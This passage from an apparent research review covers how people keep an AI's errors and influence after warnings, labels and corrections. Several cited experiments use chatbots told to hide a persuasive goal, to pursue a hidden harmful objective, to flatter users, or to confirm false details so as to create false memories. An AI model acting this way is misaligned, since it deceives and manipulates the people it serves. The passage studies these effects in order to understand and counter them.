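An error that nobody notices can become part of how a person does a task. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked volunteers to diagnose an invented disease from images of tissue containing dark and light cells. For some volunteers, more dark cells than light meant the patient had the disease, and for others the rule was reversed. Some volunteers also saw a recommendation from a supposed AI above each image. It was correct for 50 of the 60 images, but always wrong for the ten with 40 per cent dark cells.

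Those ten images were not hard, since people who worked without the AI misclassified about 6 per cent of them. After the first phase, the researchers removed the recommendations and asked everyone to continue alone. They used the same task again in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), this time telling some participants how often the AI was wrong. The table shows how often people misclassified images of the kind the AI always got wrong.

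| Images misclassified (per cent) | First phase | Second phase, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, Experiment 2: never had the AI | 6 | 5 |
| 2023, Experiment 2: had the AI first | 35 | 18 |
| 2023, Experiment 3: had the AI first | 37 | 33 |
| 2026, Experiment 1: AI, no information about its accuracy | 29 | 19 |
| 2026, Experiment 1: AI, told that 20 per cent of its advice was wrong | 13 | 7 |

People kept making the AI's mistake after it stopped advising them. They also extended it to new images that had equal numbers of dark and light cells and therefore no right answer. In Experiment 2, people who had worked with the AI classified an average of 2.9 of the five new images in line with its error, compared with 2.2 for those who had not. Irene similarly went from one false claim about two tablets to a general belief about mixing medicines.

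Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. People who have relied on an AI may need time to start looking carefully again, or they may have learned a new rule from its recommendations. The small drop from 37 to 33 per cent in Experiment 3 fits the second explanation better.

Many of these people knew that the AI made mistakes. Afterwards, 58 per cent of those who had used it in Experiment 2 reported noticing errors in its advice, as did 81 per cent of all participants in Experiment 3. In a 2026 study, people who had been told nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated its error rate at 22 per cent on average, close to the true rate of 17 per cent. They still repeatedly made the same mistake by following its advice.

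Being able to do the task did not protect people from the AI's errors either. Half the participants in Experiment 3 did the task alone first and misclassified only 7 per cent of the critical images. When the AI's recommendations appeared, they misclassified 37 per cent, even though the evidence was on the screen.

*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Vicente and others in which 86 medical students reproduced and generalised a simulated AI's systematic error after working with it. The students also kept what it had correctly taught them about other cases, so learning from an AI can do good as well as harm. Glickman and Sharot report in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* that people who repeatedly interact with biased AI systems become more biased themselves across a range of tasks.

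The evidence from outside the laboratory is less clear. If forecasters had been absorbing the errors of language models, their error patterns should have grown more alike after ChatGPT's release. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found that the correlation instead fell from 0.87 to −0.28. The mix of questions may have changed in the meantime, so this is weak evidence that forecasters resisted the models' errors, but it doesn't show that they absorbed them. The tissue experiments also have limits. They used an invented disease, so participants had no earlier knowledge of it, and the second phase followed directly after the first. The experiments therefore don't show whether participants would still have made the AI's mistake a month later.

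Telling people the AI's error rate reduced their errors. Those who had read that 20 per cent of its advice was wrong misclassified 13 per cent of the critical images while they had the AI, less than half the rate of those who had read nothing about its accuracy. The wording may matter, since people who read that 80 per cent of the advice was correct misclassified 20 per cent. The benefit was statistically clear only in the later part of the first phase, when the uninformed participants had begun to follow the AI more. After the researchers switched off the AI, the difference between the informed and uninformed groups (7 against 19 per cent) could have been due to chance. In another experiment, people who had the AI and a more general warning still made more errors than people who had no AI.

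## Whether warnings and labels remove the influence

If users often miss an AI's errors, someone else can point the errors out or at least warn users that there may be some. AI companies and lawmakers mostly rely on general disclaimers and AI labels. In experiments, neither has done much to reduce the influence of AI-written text. Notices about a specific piece of content, or about a particular chatbot's goal, have worked better, but they usually haven't removed all of the influence.

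### ChatGPT's disclaimer compared with a correction

Spearing and colleagues ran the most direct test of a disclaimer in two 2025 experiments with 1,223 American adults. Most participants read a one-sided article in favor of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and high earners eventually benefit everyone. ChatGPT wrote the article, and the researchers edited it. After a one-minute word puzzle, participants rated their agreement with seven statements on the subject.

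In the first experiment, one group saw ChatGPT's disclaimer after the article. Another group first read a 174-word source-focused inoculation, which explained that AI systems reproduce human biases and sometimes produce false claims. Neither group relied on the article significantly less than people who saw no notice. The results for the disclaimer were almost six times as likely if it had no effect as if it had one.

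The inoculation made people trust AI-generated information less in general, but they still agreed with this article. Spearing and colleagues suggest that many knew too little economics to find the flaws in its arguments. Irene would have had the same difficulty with the answer about her tablets. Whether the article appeared under ChatGPT's name or a human author's also made no reliable difference.

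For the second experiment, the researchers had ChatGPT write a new article with fabricated evidence. It cited a nonexistent Professor Michael Roberts for the claim that tax incentives had raised innovation and patent filings by 30 per cent. Some participants then read a 77-word debunking, which gave the main criticisms of the theory and explained that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and that the evidence was largely incorrect.

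The debunking reduced people's reliance on the article (*d* = 0.36). A longer inoculation had a smaller effect that could be due to chance (*d* = 0.25). The experiment does not establish that debunking works better, because the two did not differ reliably in a direct comparison. People who received both relied on the article less than people who received only one, and their answers did not differ reliably from those of a control group that had not read the misleading arguments.

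About 57 per cent of the article's effect remained after the debunking, 70 per cent after the inoculation and 24 per cent after both. These shares are estimates from the published test statistics, which can be used this way because the groups were about equal in size. The true share after both could be anything from zero to a little over half, so the combination may have eliminated the influence, as Spearing and colleagues conclude, or removed only about half of it.

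The debunking might have worked better if it had answered each of the seven misleading arguments. A full correction was also difficult because the questions asked for opinions, such as whether lower taxes for corporations and high earners "would ultimately benefit all of society". A reader can disregard Professor Roberts and still agree with that statement, perhaps because the article brought other arguments to mind. Whether two medicines interact is a narrower question with a definite answer, so a clear correction should leave less of the error's influence.

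In another respect, the experiments may have made correction easier than it is in real life, because the participants, unlike Irene, had not asked for the information and did not act on it. The experiments also presented the article outside a chatbot, as on a news site, so they don't directly test a disclaimer under a live conversation.

### Warnings that a video is fake

Influence also persists despite warnings on questions of fact. Clark and Lewandowsky asked viewers whether John Carter, a fictional local official, was guilty of a crime. A one-minute deepfake appeared to show him, secretly filmed in a bar, admitting he had taken a bribe. Viewers answered on a scale from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes). The midpoint, 0, meant "impossible to say", the sensible answer for someone with no evidence.

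In the second of their three experiments, the average guilt rating was 2.14 among people who saw the deepfake without a warning. It was 0.62 among those who first read that the video had been flagged as a deepfake. In the control group, which could not hear the incriminating words, it was −0.29. The residual influence follows from these three figures:

- Effect without a warning: 2.14 − (−0.29) = 2.43
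- Effect remaining after the warning: 0.62 − (−0.29) = 0.91
- Share remaining: 0.91 / 2.43 = 0.37, or about 37 per cent

The warning removed nearly two thirds of the video's effect. That share is uncertain because these three groups had only 34 to 48 people each. Allowing only for the uncertainty in the 0.91, the share could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 66 per cent.

Viewers also explained their ratings in their own words, and the warning was less effective by this measure. Among viewers who had read the warning, 47 per cent judged Carter guilty and cited the video as a reason, compared with 86 per cent of unwarned viewers and 10 per cent of the control group. The warning therefore left 48 per cent of the video's effect in place.

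The videos still influenced many viewers who believed the warning. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 warned viewers agreed that the video was a deepfake. Their average guilt rating was 0.87, the same as the whole warned group's, compared with −0.40 in the control group. More than half of them still used what Carter appeared to say as evidence against him. In the third experiment, in which a vegan influencer appeared to confess to eating meat, half of the viewers who accepted the warning still used the apparent confession as evidence.

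Some of the viewers who counted as accepting the warning may still have had reason to suspect the person in the video. Clark and Lewandowsky grouped the answer "maybe" with "probably" and "definitely", so the group included viewers who only leaned towards thinking the video was fake. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-three chance that a confession is genuine has some grounds for suspicion.

The fictional setting is a more serious problem. The official, John Carter, does not exist, and viewers knew almost nothing about him apart from the video. Some may have treated the experiment as a story in which he is corrupt, just as a cinema audience can judge a character guilty while knowing he is played by an actor. Clark and Lewandowsky cannot rule this out, although no viewer's written explanation suggested it. If they did, the experiments overstate how much a known fake would influence people's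 view of a real official.

### A larger test with a false witness

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, each with 1,250 British adults, in which warnings reduced a deepfake's influence but did not remove it. Everyone read a briefing about a hit-and-run crash. Most then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness said the driver was Christian Whittaker, a fictional local politician. Some of these viewers first read that the video had been "flagged as a deepfake, and therefore the content is likely to be false". In both experiments, warned viewers thought Whittaker less likely to be guilty than unwarned viewers did, but more likely than people who had read only the briefing.

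The researchers also tried to make the witness less believable, expecting this to strengthen the warning. In the first experiment they gave her an Indian accent instead of a British one, because earlier research had found that listeners trust foreign accents less. But British participants believed the Indian-accented version more. Spearing and colleagues suspect that people notice the flaws in an artificial voice more easily when the accent is familiar.

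In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected family doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. Viewers relied less on the socialite's accusation, but the warning also reduced guilt ratings by less for the socialite than for the doctor, perhaps because the socialite's accusation had less influence to begin with. The warning and the bad reputation together removed only about half of the effect that the doctor's accusation had without a warning.

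Judging from the test statistics, the warning alone removed roughly a third of the effect of the doctor's accusation. That is a much smaller reduction than in the John Carter experiment, and this sample was several times larger. But this warning described the content only as "likely" to be false, which gave viewers some reason to remain suspicious. The briefing also named no other suspect. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people kept using the accusation because rejecting it left them not knowing who was driving when the crash happened, the same kind of gap as in the warehouse story.

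The table shows the share of the original effect that remained in each experiment where it can be calculated. The figures for the two studies by Spearing and colleagues are estimates from their test statistics.

| Notice | Experiment | Effect remaining (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's disclaimer | Spearing and colleagues, 2025, Experiment 1 | 90 |
| Short inoculation | Same | 89 |
| Longer inoculation | Spearing and colleagues, 2025, Experiment 2 | 70 |
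| Debunking | Same | 57 |
| Longer inoculation and debunking | Same | 24 |
| Specific warning before a deepfake confession | Clark and Lewandowsky, Experiment 2 | 37 |
| Specific warning before a deepfake of a respected witness | Spearing and colleagues, 2026, Experiment 2 | About 67 |

The figures for the disclaimer and the short inoculation are statistically indistinguishable from 100 per cent. The differences between studies are harder to interpret, since an article about economics and a video of a confession influence people in different ways. Viewers also read the two specific warnings just before the video started, an advantage that real warnings often lack. In the 2026 study, the warning stayed on the screen by itself for at least five seconds.

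### Suggestions that become the user's own words

Warnings had no measurable effect in an experiment on AI writing assistants, which Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues published in *Science Advances* as *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*. The 2,582 participants wrote short essays, some of them with an assistant that suggested how to continue. Dolan (2026) describes the study in detail in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

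In the first of two experiments, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. The assistant offered phrases of about 24 words in favour of the tests, and writers could accept one by pressing the tab key. On a five-point scale, those who had the assistant ended nearly half a point closer to the view it promoted than those who wrote alone. Attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of its suggestions. Another group read the same arguments as a list before writing, and their attitudes shifted less.

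In the second experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers told some participants before writing that the AI assistant was biased, and told others straight afterwards. Both groups' attitudes shifted as much as those of participants who weren't told. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

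The experiments did not identify the cause, but Williams-Ceci mentions three possibilities: people may adjust their attitudes to match what they have written, infer their attitudes from it, or find the suggested arguments easier to recall. In each case, the new opinion no longer depends on trusting the assistant. The students who wrote down an explanation for their rule about firefighters were in a similar position. Irene may have strengthened her own belief in the interaction by explaining it to her sister.

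This would explain the debriefing's failure better than the advance warning's, because people who knew about the bias beforehand could have discounted each suggestion as it appeared. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a notice has to appear beside the biased suggestions to have any effect.

The study is better evidence that influence persists after a warning than that errors persist. Participants learned that the suggestions were biased, not that they were false. A new argument can give someone good reasons to change their mind about the death penalty, even if a biased assistant suggested it. Participants might have dropped a statistic in their essays if someone had told them it was invented.

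The experiments also measured attitudes only shortly after the writing task. A laboratory task makes people engage with a subject that may hardly come up in ordinary life. In the field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved other participants by 0.36, about ten times as much.

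Single-session experiments may therefore exaggerate how much AI changes opinions that people rarely discuss with it. They don't necessarily exaggerate the share of an influence that remains after a warning, which the field experiment did not test. The objection also doesn't apply well to Irene, who raised the subject herself because she wanted an answer.

### Labels that identify the content as AI

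AI labels give readers less information than any of these warnings. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had generated the message, some read that a human policy expert had written it, and the rest were told nothing about the author.

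Labels did not significantly change how persuasive the messages were, although over 90 per cent of the people who saw one believed it. On average, the messages raised support for the policy by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The estimated difference in this effect between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points, with a plausible range from −1.7 to 2.0. The label also did not change how accurate people judged the messages to be.

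Readers who ignored the label were not necessarily making a mistake. Gallegos and colleagues had corrected the factual errors in the messages, so these readers were not relying on anything false. The word "expert" in the label may also have offset any distrust of AI.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a label in live conversation. In the last week of July 2026, just before the duties in Article 50 of the EU AI Act began, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them to support a policy. One group saw the EU's label for AI-generated content on a card before the chat, and a banner throughout. Their support for the policy rose by 13.1 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 12.6 points in a group without the label.

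In the labelled group, 98 per cent of people remembered the label afterwards, so they had not overlooked it. But it contained nothing new for them, since at least 98 per cent of people in every group knew that they had been talking to an AI. Of those who had seen no label, 30 per cent falsely remembered one. A notice that users are talking to a machine cannot make them more cautious if they already know it.

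A more explicit warning can change what people think of a chatbot without removing the influence of its advice. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a dispute from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the person's behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no notice, and another saw a banner that read "This chatbot is AI, not human." Two more groups saw a banner warning that the chatbot might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and one of these two banners added that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

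The plain AI notice had no detectable effect. Both explicit warnings made people trust the chatbot less and rate it as less objective, but they remained about as convinced that they had been in the right and were no more inclined to apologise or make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, and the warnings did not change that feeling.

The disputes were real, so a fictional setting cannot explain this result. But the evidence that the warnings failed is weaker than the paper's title implies. Both explicit warnings slightly lowered people's belief that they were in the right. The differences could be due to chance, but the study could not rule out a reduction of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Everyone talked to the flattering version of the chatbot, so the share of its influence that remained after the warnings can't be calculated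 from this study.

Labels have worked better on images, where the use of AI is itself a reason to doubt the claim. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with AI-generated images that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. One post claimed that Donald Trump had confronted police officers while they were arresting him.

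In the first of two experiments, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief in a post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations. A "manipulated" label lowered it by 0.27 and a "false" label by 0.23, although the gap between "false" and "AI-generated" could be due to chance. In the second experiment, a label saying that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34.

These are modest effects on real examples of misinformation. The labels were small banners below the image, and some participants admitted missing theirs at first. Wittenberg and colleagues did not measure the beliefs of people who had never seen the posts, so it is unknown how much influence remained. The label that mentioned only AI had no measurable effect on people's willingness to share a post.

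### Telling users what the chatbot is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the same AI label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method of persuasion and the order to conceal its goal. The average shift in support in this group was 6.3 points, half the shift among participants who saw no notice. These participants argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they did not leave it sooner. The experiment cannot establish whether disclosing the position, the method or the concealment mattered most.

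Notices attached to individual messages removed even more of a chatbot's influence in an experiment reported in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026). The 488 participants asked a language model with a harmful hidden objective for advice. For some of them, the chat window identified the manipulative tactics in the model's replies, such as flattery or an appeal to authority, and explained what hidden aim they might serve. These participants' beliefs moved 78 per cent less towards the model's objective than those of participants who saw no notices.

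The placement of the notices seems to have mattered. Before the experiment, Smith and colleagues watched 12 people use an early version of the design. The participants read the short tags under each message and opened the explanations behind them. A side panel with a complete record of the manipulation overwhelmed them, so they rarely used it. This fits Williams-Ceci's suggestion that people need the notice at the moment of influence, although the tags were also far more detailed than a single warning about bias.

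Nobody yet knows how long such notices would keep working. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that people could grow used to a disclosure they see in every conversation. They also point out that a disclosure depends on the chatbot's operator reporting honestly, so they want disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

Both designs work by exposing a purpose the user did not know about. The chatbot that misinformed Irene had no hidden purpose. Its instructions presumably told it to be helpful, so reading them would, if anything, have reassured her. To correct an unintended error, a user needs to know which claim is wrong and why, and only a specific warning or a correction can provide that.

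### The cost to true information

A notice that makes people doubt an AI can also stop them from learning something true. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans who held a common misconception about economics, such as the belief that a government's budget works like a household's. ChatGPT, instructed to remain truthful, tried to persuade them of the view that most academic economists hold. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed.

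The strongest version of this message reduced ChatGPT's effect by 28 per cent. The share of people who gave up their misconception entirely fell from 34 per cent without the message to 22 per cent with it. People who had read it wrote and argued more, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. Although the message protected false beliefs, it may have succeeded where Spearing and colleagues' inoculation failed because it gave people a partisan motive to resist.

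Clark and Lewandowsky found a similar drawback in their deepfake experiments. A generic warning that deepfakes exist lowered the guilt rating for the fake confession from 2.14 to 0.73. This left 42 per cent of the effect, and the warning worked almost as well as the specific one. But it made people no more likely to think the video was fake. It also lowered the rating for a genuine version of the confession, from 2.18 to 1.49. Viewers had apparently become less willing to rely on any video, so Clark and Lewandowsky recommend against generic warnings.

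A mistaken specific warning did at least as much damage. When the researchers falsely flagged the genuine confession as a deepfake, the guilt rating fell to 1.29. A politician caught on a real recording could benefit similarly by persuading a platform to flag it as fake.

AI labels can mislead people about both labelled and unlabelled content. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI-generated images. But they also made people more sceptical of true claims with AI-generated images, and more willing to accept false claims with human-made images.

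A correct warning or debunking about one specific claim does less harm, because it gives people no general reason to doubt other claims. It can still make them somewhat doubtful of material shown beside the false content. In the hit-and-run experiments, viewers who had read that the witness was a deepfake also rated the voiceover about her as less reliable, although the warning did not mention the voiceover.

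## Whether users remember what came from the AI

Suppose the company behind Irene's chatbot announces that its answers about medicines were unreliable for several months. Irene can act on this only if she knows which of her beliefs came from the chatbot. If it told her not to take two tablets together, but she thinks the pharmacist said so, she will keep avoiding the combination after reading the announcement. The same applies to general warnings about chatbots, such as a disclaimer or a newspaper story about invented answers. A correction that names the false claim is easier to use, because she doesn't need to know where she got the claim.

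Users have to remember that a claim came from an AI before they can discount it for that reason, but remembering may not be enough. In the waterworks experiment by Hey and colleagues, people who learned late that an accusation came from an unreliable blogger did not discount it.

### How people work out where a memory came from

The psychologists Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay set out the source-monitoring framework in their 1993 article *Source Monitoring*. *Monitoring what is real* lists the kinds of detail from which people infer a memory's source: time and place, sights and sounds, meaning and emotion, and traces of their own thinking. For example, someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures will probably conclude that they heard it on the radio, and someone who remembers working out an idea will probably conclude that it was their own.

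People also judge where a statement came from by which source is plausible. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of a reader who attributes a statement to a left-wing newspaper because it fits the newspaper's politics. Such guesses are often right, but they fail when a source does something unexpected. If a chatbot invents a drug interaction, for instance, a user may later attribute the claim to a pharmacist because it sounds like something a pharmacist would say.

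According to *The effect of disagreement on children's source memory performance*, people seem to store most of their beliefs without recording the source, and this can happen even when the source's reliability helped convince them. A user may believe a claim because she trusts the chatbot, then remember the claim but not its source.

Remembering where information came from is harder than remembering the information itself. *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* notes that it gets even harder when people pay little attention or when the sources are similar. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer, a search summary and a health website on the same phone within five minutes will have few details to tell them apart a month later.

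### Their own ideas and the chatbot's

In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested how well people remember which work they did themselves and which they did with a chatbot. The 184 participants, from the United States and Britain, came up with five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then wrote a sentence about each idea. For some items they did both steps alone, for some they used a chatbot for both, and for the rest they used it for only one. When they used the chatbot, they had to copy its text and could edit it only by deleting words, so it was clear who had written what.

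About six days later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether they had come up with the idea behind it alone or with AI, and then answered the same question about the wording. Guessing would give the right answer about half the time.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea (per cent) | Right about the sentence (per cent) |
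|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4 | 91.5 |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7 | 79.0 |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0 | 80.0 |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3 | 89.2 |

When people had put a chatbot's idea into their own words, they credited themselves with the idea 62 per cent of the time, so they identified its source less accurately than chance. One explanation, from the source-monitoring framework, is that they remembered the effort of writing the sentence and took it as a sign that the idea was theirs. Irene put the chatbot's claim into her own words when she warned her sister.

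People were good at remembering where their work came from when one source had supplied everything. They were right more than 90 per cent of the time about work they had done entirely alone. When the chatbot had supplied both the idea and the sentence, they were right about the source of the idea 79 per cent of the time and the source of the sentence 89 per cent of the time. A user who pastes a chatbot's answer into a document unchanged therefore has a good chance of remembering a week later where it came from. But users who have absorbed an error have often reasoned from it or explained it to someone, so the words they remember are partly their own.

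The percentages in the table make people's memory look better than it was, because many guesses are right. Zindulka and colleagues used a statistical model to separate remembering from guessing, and estimated that participants remembered the source of 39 per cent of the ideas and 62 per cent of the sentences they recognised. When participants guessed, they tended to claim ideas as their own and to credit sentences to the AI. Part of the difference between ideas and sentences probably comes from the test, which showed people the sentences but not the original ideas.

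At the end, participants overestimated their own accuracy fairly mildly, by 12 per cent for ideas and 6 per cent for sentences. Their confidence in individual answers is more worrying. For chatbot ideas they had put into their own words, their confidence averaged 80 out of 100, compared with 85 for work they had done entirely alone, and it was almost unrelated to whether they were right. A user who rechecks only the beliefs whose origin feels doubtful would miss many that came from the chatbot.

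More than half the participants in Zindulka and colleagues' study mentioned writing style as a clue, but style alone is unlikely to be a reliable substitute for memory. In Loth, Kappes and Pahl's *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people could not reliably distinguish news texts written by language models from those written by humans. Zindulka and colleagues point out that their participants did much better on sentences, and take this as evidence of real memory. But people may also find it easier to recognise their own style than to judge a stranger's.

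The experiment had no group that worked with another person, so it doesn't show that people forget an idea's source more easily when it came from AI than when it came from a colleague. Earlier studies of brainstorming found that people unknowingly claim each other's ideas too. The chatbot's suggestions were also harmless proposals, whereas an absorbed error is a claim about facts. Participants produced 40 ideas and 40 sentences in a single session, which gave them many similar items to confuse.

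They also had no access to their chats during the test. Real users can often look up an old conversation if they suspect that a chatbot was involved. In the University of Bayreuth's press release *Bayreuth Study Reveals Memory Gaps Regarding AI-Generated Content* (2026), Zindulka calls it unrealistic to expect students to disclose their AI use from memory. The release recommends documenting the work from the start.

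### Whether readers register that a source is AI

People who only read AI content may remember even less about its source. In *Who—or What—Told You?*, Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026) asked 101 German speakers to imagine researching for a pub quiz. Participants read short descriptions of six websites, three with AI-written content and three with human-written. They then saw 84 trivia statements, each on a simplified screenshot of one of the sites. In a surprise test, they had to say which site each statement had come from, or that it was new.

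People's wrong answers show whether they remembered the type of source. Someone who has forgotten that a statement about volleyball came from ChatGPT, but remembers that an AI wrote it, might guess Gemini but won't guess Wikipedia. Someone who never registered the difference could guess either. Metzger and colleagues used the pattern of errors to estimate how often people still knew the type of source after forgetting the particular site. The estimate was 12 per cent for human-written sites and zero, with a margin of error of about 12 points, for AI-written ones.

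This is weak evidence that AI sources are especially forgettable, because participants remembered hardly any sources. They recognised the statements well but remembered the exact site for only about 1 per cent of those from AI sites and 5 per cent of those from human sites. Metzger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may not have paid attention to the sources. Participants had little reason to, since nobody had told them that some sites were less reliable or that a test would follow. Irene typed her question, waited for the answer and acted on it, so she had more to remember the chatbot by. The experiment is more like skimming a page of search results with an AI summary at the top.

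### False memories after talking to a chatbot

People can also confuse what a chatbot told them with what they saw. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 200 people watched a silent security video of an armed robbery at a shop. Fifty went straight to a memory test. The others first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which had a false premise. One of these questions asked about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

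Some participants answered the questions on a form and some in a chat with a fixed script. The rest talked to a chatbot based on GPT-4, which the researchers had instructed to confirm the false details and elaborate on them. If someone agreed that there had been a camera by the car, the chatbot praised the answer and explained how the footage could help identify the robbers. When one participant doubted that any of the robbers had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this did not match its records. The participant later reported having seen the tattoo.

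| False memories, average out of five | Same session | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions before the test | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Misleading questions on a form | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Misleading questions from a scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4 chatbot that confirmed the errors | 1.82 | 1.84 |

The misleading questions alone doubled the number of false memories, and the GPT-4 chatbot more than tripled it. Chan and colleagues stress that the chatbot group had just as many false memories a week later. However, the number in the control group had nearly doubled by then, perhaps because the first memory test had itself mentioned things like the tattoo. The difference between the two groups therefore shrank by about a third, from 1.28 false memories to 0.82. After a week, people who had talked to the chatbot were still more confident in their false memories than the control group was (1.12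 compared with 0.68, on a scale from 0 to 3).

An ordinary chatbot isn't instructed to reinforce errors, although one that tends to agree with its users could do so by accident. The researchers also didn't correct anyone during the week, so the experiment doesn't show whether a correction would have removed the false memories.

Several of the same researchers then tested subtler misinformation in *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025). Each of the 180 participants read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. Some then read an AI summary of it, others discussed it with a chatbot, and a control group did neither. Half the summaries and half the chatbots mixed false points in with true ones. Immediately afterwards, participants said whether each of 15 points, five of them false, had appeared in the original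 article.

*Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that people who had talked to a misleading chatbot falsely remembered more points than any other group and correctly remembered the fewest. A misleading summary did less harm, and the difference between the summary group and the control group could have been due to chance. Each group had only 36 people, and nobody tested them again later.

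The false memories in this experiment are source errors, because participants credited the article with something that only the chatbot had told them. Such errors can make a false claim more convincing. A reader who would discount a chatbot's figure may accept it if they misremember it as coming from a newspaper.

Fake pictures may be especially confusing, because people take visual detail as a sign that they really saw something. In a related MIT Media Lab study, AI-generated videos made from AI-edited versions of images people had seen produced 2.05 times as many false recollections as a control condition.

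Two later studies suggest that such confusion is not always permanent or decisive, though neither used a chatbot to mislead people. In *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, Smołka and Rubínová (2026) showed 309 people four similar surveillance videos and then gave them false details in another person's account. Warning people afterwards made them less likely to accept those details in a recognition test, so they could apparently still tell where some of their memories came from once they had a reason to.

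*Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment* (Xie, 2026) reanalysed data from 275 mock jurors who had encountered false details during a simulated deliberation. False details that favoured the prosecution more clearly affected what participants remembered as trial evidence than how they judged the case. People can therefore misremember a detail's source without relying on the detail much in a decision.

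### The sleeper effect

During the Second World War, the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues measured American soldiers' opinions after they had watched an army propaganda film. The difference in opinion between soldiers who had seen the film and those who had not was larger after nine weeks than after five days. Hovland's team called this the sleeper effect and suggested that the soldiers had at first distrusted the film and later forgotten where their opinions came from.

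In the team's later experiments, people could still name an untrustworthy source weeks afterward when asked, which counted against simple forgetting. The team then proposed that people no longer thought of the source when they recalled the message. This resembles the retrieval-failure account of continued influence.

Other researchers struggled to reproduce the effect. Persuasion usually fades with time, whoever the source is, and two psychologists asked in the title of a 1974 paper whether it was time to lay the sleeper effect to rest. Its defenders replied that the failed studies had not met the necessary conditions. The message has to be persuasive, and the reason for distrust has to be strong enough to suppress its effect at first. The delay has to be long enough for the distrust to fade, but not so long that the message stops being persuasive too. Experiments that met these conditions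 did find the effect. It seems to be real, but it may be uncommon because the conditions are hard to meet.

In 17 experiments published in 1988, Anthony Pratkanis and colleagues found a sleeper effect mostly when people received the message before learning of a reason to distrust it. A 2004 meta-analysis by Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín came to the same conclusion, and also found that the effect was larger when both the message and the reason for distrust had made a strong impression at first.

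A general disclaimer under a chatbot's answer comes after the message, where the risk of a sleeper effect is greater, but it probably makes too weak an impression to cause one. In the experiment by Spearing and colleagues, ChatGPT's disclaimer barely reduced an article's influence, so there was little influence to return later. The danger is greater for a reader who takes a strong warning seriously, such as one who rejects an article on learning that the professor it cites does not exist. Months later, that reader may remember the professor's figures but forget why they dismissed them.

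Showing the warning first may only partly help. In 2021, Rebecca Grady, Peter Ditto and Elizabeth Loftus tested warnings on fake headlines, expecting that a warning shown before the headline would prevent a sleeper effect. Belief in the headlines still rose over two weeks, but by less than when the warning appeared with the headline. None of these experiments involved a chatbot.

### Remembering the correction

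In June, Irene remembers neither that the claim came from a chatbot nor that the pharmacist denied it. Remembering either fact could have protected her. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* (Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues, 2025) tested how much keeping a corrected belief depends on remembering the correction.

American adults rated the accuracy of true and false headlines, including a false one that said Virginia received the most federal money (it was California). They then saw corrections to some of the false headlines. They rated the headlines again immediately, and once more after either a week (351 people) or a month (another 369). Each time, they also rated how sure they were that they had seen a correction.

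On average, belief in the false headlines fell after a correction and then partly recovered. Even after a month, it was still lower than for false headlines that nobody had corrected. But the averages combine very different results:

- **Certain of the correction both times.** Belief fell sharply and was still well below its starting level at the end.
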